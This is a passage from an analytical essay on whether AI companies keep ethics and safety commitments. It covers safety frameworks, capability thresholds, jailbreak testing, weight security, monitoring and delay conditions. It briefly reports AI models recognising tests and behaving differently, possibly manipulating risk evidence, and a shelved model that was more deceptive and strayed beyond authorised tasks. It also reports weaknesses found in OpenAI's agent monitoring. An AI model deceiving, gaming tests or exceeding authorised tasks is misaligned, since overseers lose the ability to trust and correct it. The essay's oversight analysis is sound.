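Interviews with the people responsible for carrying out AI principles help explain these failures. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so within the previous three years. Many had set up procedures, such as ethics checks before a release, standard documents and reusable software, but these often failed to change the products.

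Companies kept these promises unevenly mainly because ethics staff had no authority over products. They had to persuade product teams, whose deadlines and goals often conflicted with theirs, and they depended on support from senior leaders. They also found it hard to argue for preventing harms that had not happened yet.

Ali, Christin and colleagues at Stanford reached similar conclusions in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). The workers they interviewed struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers rewarded progress on numerical targets, and ethics is hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. People who raised problems also took a personal risk.

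OpenAI's Superalignment team fits this account. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss Altman, who soon returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the team's shortage of chips then got worse, though another said the team had been short of chips from the start.

Interviews are limited evidence because ethics staff may overestimate how often they were right, and a product manager might describe the same dispute as a reasonable decision to launch. Neither study can show how often a company overruled a sound objection.

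Ahlawat and colleagues also found that ethics staff made progress when they could present a change as a way to comply with regulation or improve the product. Problems they couldn't present in either way tended to go unaddressed. The published scores show a similar pattern. All 16 companies that signed the White House commitments reported what their models can do, which helps sell the models, but far fewer reported safety tests, which could help someone sue the company. OpenAI likewise held back its text watermark until after EU law began to require marking.

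## What current safety commitments depend on

AI companies now also make promises about much larger harms than an unfair loan refusal, such as models helping people build biological weapons. They make these promises in safety frameworks, published policies that tie tests of dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have adopted one.

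Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones. The other two cover AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage, and systems that can automate research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels.

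To keep current safety commitments, a company needs tests that detect dangerous capabilities, safeguards against misuse, and protection for the model's weights. It also needs training and monitoring that keep the model from doing harm on its own, and it has to be willing to delay when any of these falls short.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A test can show that a model has an ability but can't rule one out, because the testers may have chosen the wrong tasks or the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously tried had failed. METR wrote that it couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities without developing more hard tasks. It still judged, drawing partly on information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't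 fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. Its policy now calls for an argument that a model is safe, and the company says its best tests change too often to write into a policy. That is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders without a pass-or-fail test.

The threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on one estimate. A company meets it if, among other conditions, AI doubles the rate of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they normally would in two. If models normally improve by a factor of b each year, a speed-up of k gives

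yearly improvement = bᵏ

In the policy's example, b is 9 because computing power and efficiency each triple. Doubling the rate of progress therefore means an 81-fold improvement in a year, rather than 18-fold.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had seen the private version of Anthropic's report, calculated from its figures that k was 1.97. With b = 9, that is a 76-fold improvement instead of the 81-fold one at k = 2, and the difference is probably smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned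 towards thinking they had not.

On 10 November Anthropic disclosed, in a filing for its share sale, that it had now met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, but did not say which models or how much acceleration it expected. Acting on a forecast makes sense, because faster progress is measured after the research that caused it. But as Zinner notes, readers have too little of the evidence to assess the decision.

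### Safeguards against misuse

Developers try to stop misuse with classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and they pay outsiders to look for ways around them. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the unusually testable goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. An automated system outperformed the bounty hunters who had tested Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The result, which Anthropic graded itself, shows that the company has become better at finding vulnerabilities, but not how many remain.

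Classifiers run on the developer's servers, so they don't protect a model that people download. Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model itself. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

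Moonshot's method raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, so the model still scored about 81% on the test. The previous model had scored 33%, so removing the material cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since then. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which developers want to keep, and this probably explains the small effect. Anyone who downloads the model can also train it on the missing material.

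In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still prepared to release it, with stronger safeguards, so the safety of the release depends on how well those safeguards work.

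### Protecting the weights

The research institute RAND grades protection against the theft of a model's weights from Security Level 1 to Security Level 5. Level 4 should stop most operations by the leading state hacking groups. Anthropic recommends roughly Level 4 to the whole industry for models that can automate research. Its own commitments are different, and include ambitious security research projects and complete logs of critical development work that AI can search for threats.

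In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it through a jailbreak than through theft. Google raised its security standard for misuse risks in April 2026 to what it calls Security Level 2+. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

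Weight security was the weakest result in the White House scores, at least in public evidence, and it is still hard to judge from outside. The absence of a known theft is weak evidence of security because a theft could go undetected. Better evidence would come from companies inviting skilled attackers to try to steal the weights and letting them publish whether they succeeded.

### Alignment training and monitoring

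Developers also have to prevent models from misbehaving when nobody has asked them to. They try to give a model good dispositions through alignment training and to catch any remaining misbehavior through monitoring.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that some alignment training carries over to very different situations. Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour to about zero on one test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training on Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits, a failure similar to that of debiased word embeddings.

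In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote, in the update on Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but it is more recent than the other account and covers more kinds of training. The two accounts are compatible because some methods generalize and others don't. A developer can't tell which ones do from the test it trained for.

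Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much the case for safety relies on judgement. The company argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive tendency to misbehave that it has failed to notice. It also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence for that claim. The report includes Claude's own review of the assessment. In its policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that developers should then consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

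OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them, and adding blocking safeguards for the public. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents during three weeks of testing with deep access. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim.

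Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's newest monitoring at about 20% more computation.

### When companies say they will delay

Holding back a model requires no new technique, so this part of a framework depends almost entirely on the company's willingness. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic withdrew that unconditional commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

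Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite partly as a gain in transparency, and it did add regular public risk reports. But the company now separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, about which it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its firm commitments to delay apply when it has developed a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and they depend on what its competitors are doing:

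| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
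| A competitor is close, and its protections are weak or unknown | No commitment to delay |

The last row describes an ordinary race, in which the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it might pause in other cases too, and says it "would strongly consider" doing so. A promise to consider pausing is about as firm as Google's 2018 promise to "seek to avoid" unfair bias.

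OpenAI loosened its conditions in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium risk". Its April 2025 framework allows it to "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the critical level. Google DeepMind promises "proactive mitigation plans" in its public summary for models that reach its capability levels. These plans could include a delay but don't have to.

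Companies have delayed models over safety concerns. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It had been more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic held back its newest model for six weeks to develop better protections, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei said that he could extend the delay in January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

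These decisions are good evidence that companies can delay a model even in a close race, but weaker evidence that the written conditions work. OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra on its alignment, while the three areas its 2025 framework tracks are all capabilities. Anthropic announced its delay in an essay calling for new laws. Both companies acted on their own judgement, which could also have led them to go ahead.

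### Whether the old record predicts the new one

Companies have diluted earlier promises, and their new commitments share some of the same faults, including vague wording. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, and its chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether an argument is strong enough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stricter requirements for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risks. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

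The commitments also rely on unfinished science, as IBM's promise of explanations did. Aviation and nuclear power companies prepare safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them equally rigorous for AI is hard. OpenAI is more candid here than IBM was in 2018, but the methods are still missing.

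Outsiders can check more than they could in 2018, though usually under conditions the company sets. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said this was because the material could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it did not aim to verify Anthropic's compliance with any threshold in its policies. Frontier Risk finds that Google's framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

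The most worrying precedent is that companies have dropped commitments for reasons unrelated to technical feasibility. Google dropped its pledge on weapons after almost seven years, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause after less than two and a half years. Both announced the change openly and cited what competitors might do. Commitments give little protection if companies drop them when competition becomes intense, because that is the period they were written for.

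The comparison has limits, because the new frameworks contain thresholds that someone can dispute with numbers. METR could calculate that Anthropic's speed-up was 1.97 and argue about whether that was close enough to 2, whereas nobody could have made such a calculation about a promise to seek to avoid unjust impacts. But thresholds have their own weaknesses. Anthropic revised the one for automated research in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Zvi complains in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework covers only dangers that are specific, named and measurable, so an unexpected one could fall outside it.

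California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Rules in New York and the EU also draw on company frameworks. Breaking a published commitment can therefore be illegal, which was rarely true of the 2018 principles. But California lets a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

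Companies also often address legal requirements in documents separate from their better-known safety policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover its duties in California and the EU, and uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles California's requirements in separate documents. The law may therefore not bind either company to everything in its better-known policy.

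Research budgets have grown enormously, and money can solve some of the problems that earlier efforts could not. No proof rules out better monitoring the way Chouldechova's proof rules out equal error rates. But the same money creates pressure to move quickly. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, released a statement criticising the company's risk-taking. The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

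The old sample is also small and selective. Of the four firms whose 2018 principles set the pattern, only Google is among the three that wrote these frameworks. Deutsche Telekom's statements about flawless algorithms provide almost no evidence about Anthropic. The White House commitments are a closer comparison because all three developers made them.

The kind of promise is a better guide to whether it will be kept than the company that made it. Companies have mostly kept promises that cost little, helped to sell a product or were backed by law. Readers can therefore reasonably expect developers to keep testing their models and publishing reports. They have much less reason to rely on expensive protections that outsiders can't see, or on promises to wait while a rival moves ahead.

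### Who should do the checking

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that voluntary commitments are no longer enough and proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. Such access could fix one weakness of the earlier METR reviews, in which Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report. They expected better terms in future.

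*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, 2026). The worry is reasonable, because a company worth over a trillion dollars can afford costly audits more easily than a start-up can. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers, as Anthropic's policy recommends.

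In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticised Amodei's September essay, questioning whether the industry should police itself at all. He pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it. If Karpf is right, the remedy is a law creating a stronger regulator, whereas Sacks's complaint is an argument against such a law. Neither objection shows that outside testing cannot work.

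Verification depends most on who controls the evaluators. METR was not paid for its work on Opus 5.5, which avoids one conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. A law could give evaluators the right to choose their own tests and publish their conclusions, with exceptions for real trade secrets and dangerous details.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats gain control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and could push through an AI bill, although the White House may oppose it. OpenAI made its own proposal for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay.

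### Questions to ask about any commitment

A reader without access to a company's systems can still ask four questions about a promise:

- Is the outcome measurable? Somebody should be able to describe a result that would show the company had failed.
- Has it worked outside the laboratory? A method may fail against people who are trying to defeat it, or when staff are in a hurry.
- Who can check? The answer should include someone whom the company can't overrule or dismiss.
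- What happens if it fails? The company may have a second safeguard, or the harm may be permanent.

Here is how four of the present commitments do:

| Commitment | Measurable? | Worked outside the laboratory? | Who can check? | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as bounty hunters | Yes | Partly, on one company's classifiers | Mainly the company | Some jailbreaks stay open until an attacker finds them |
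| Stop thieves from taking the weights | Only if a theft comes to light | Unknown | Testers whom the company lets in | The company cannot get the weights back |
| Train models not to misbehave | Partly, on chosen tests | Mixed results | Testers with access to the model | Monitoring has to catch the misbehaviour |
| Delay a model that fails safety tests | Yes, if the company publishes the tests | Yes, twice in autumn 2026 | Anyone can see the delay, but few can see the results | People use a model with known faults |

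The answer to the last question determines how demanding to be about the others. If a text watermark fails, some AI writing goes unrecognised, so a company can reasonably deploy an imperfect one and improve it later. If someone steals the weights of a model with Astra's hacking skills, the company cannot undo the theft, so people have good reason to want outside evidence of the company's security before the model exists.
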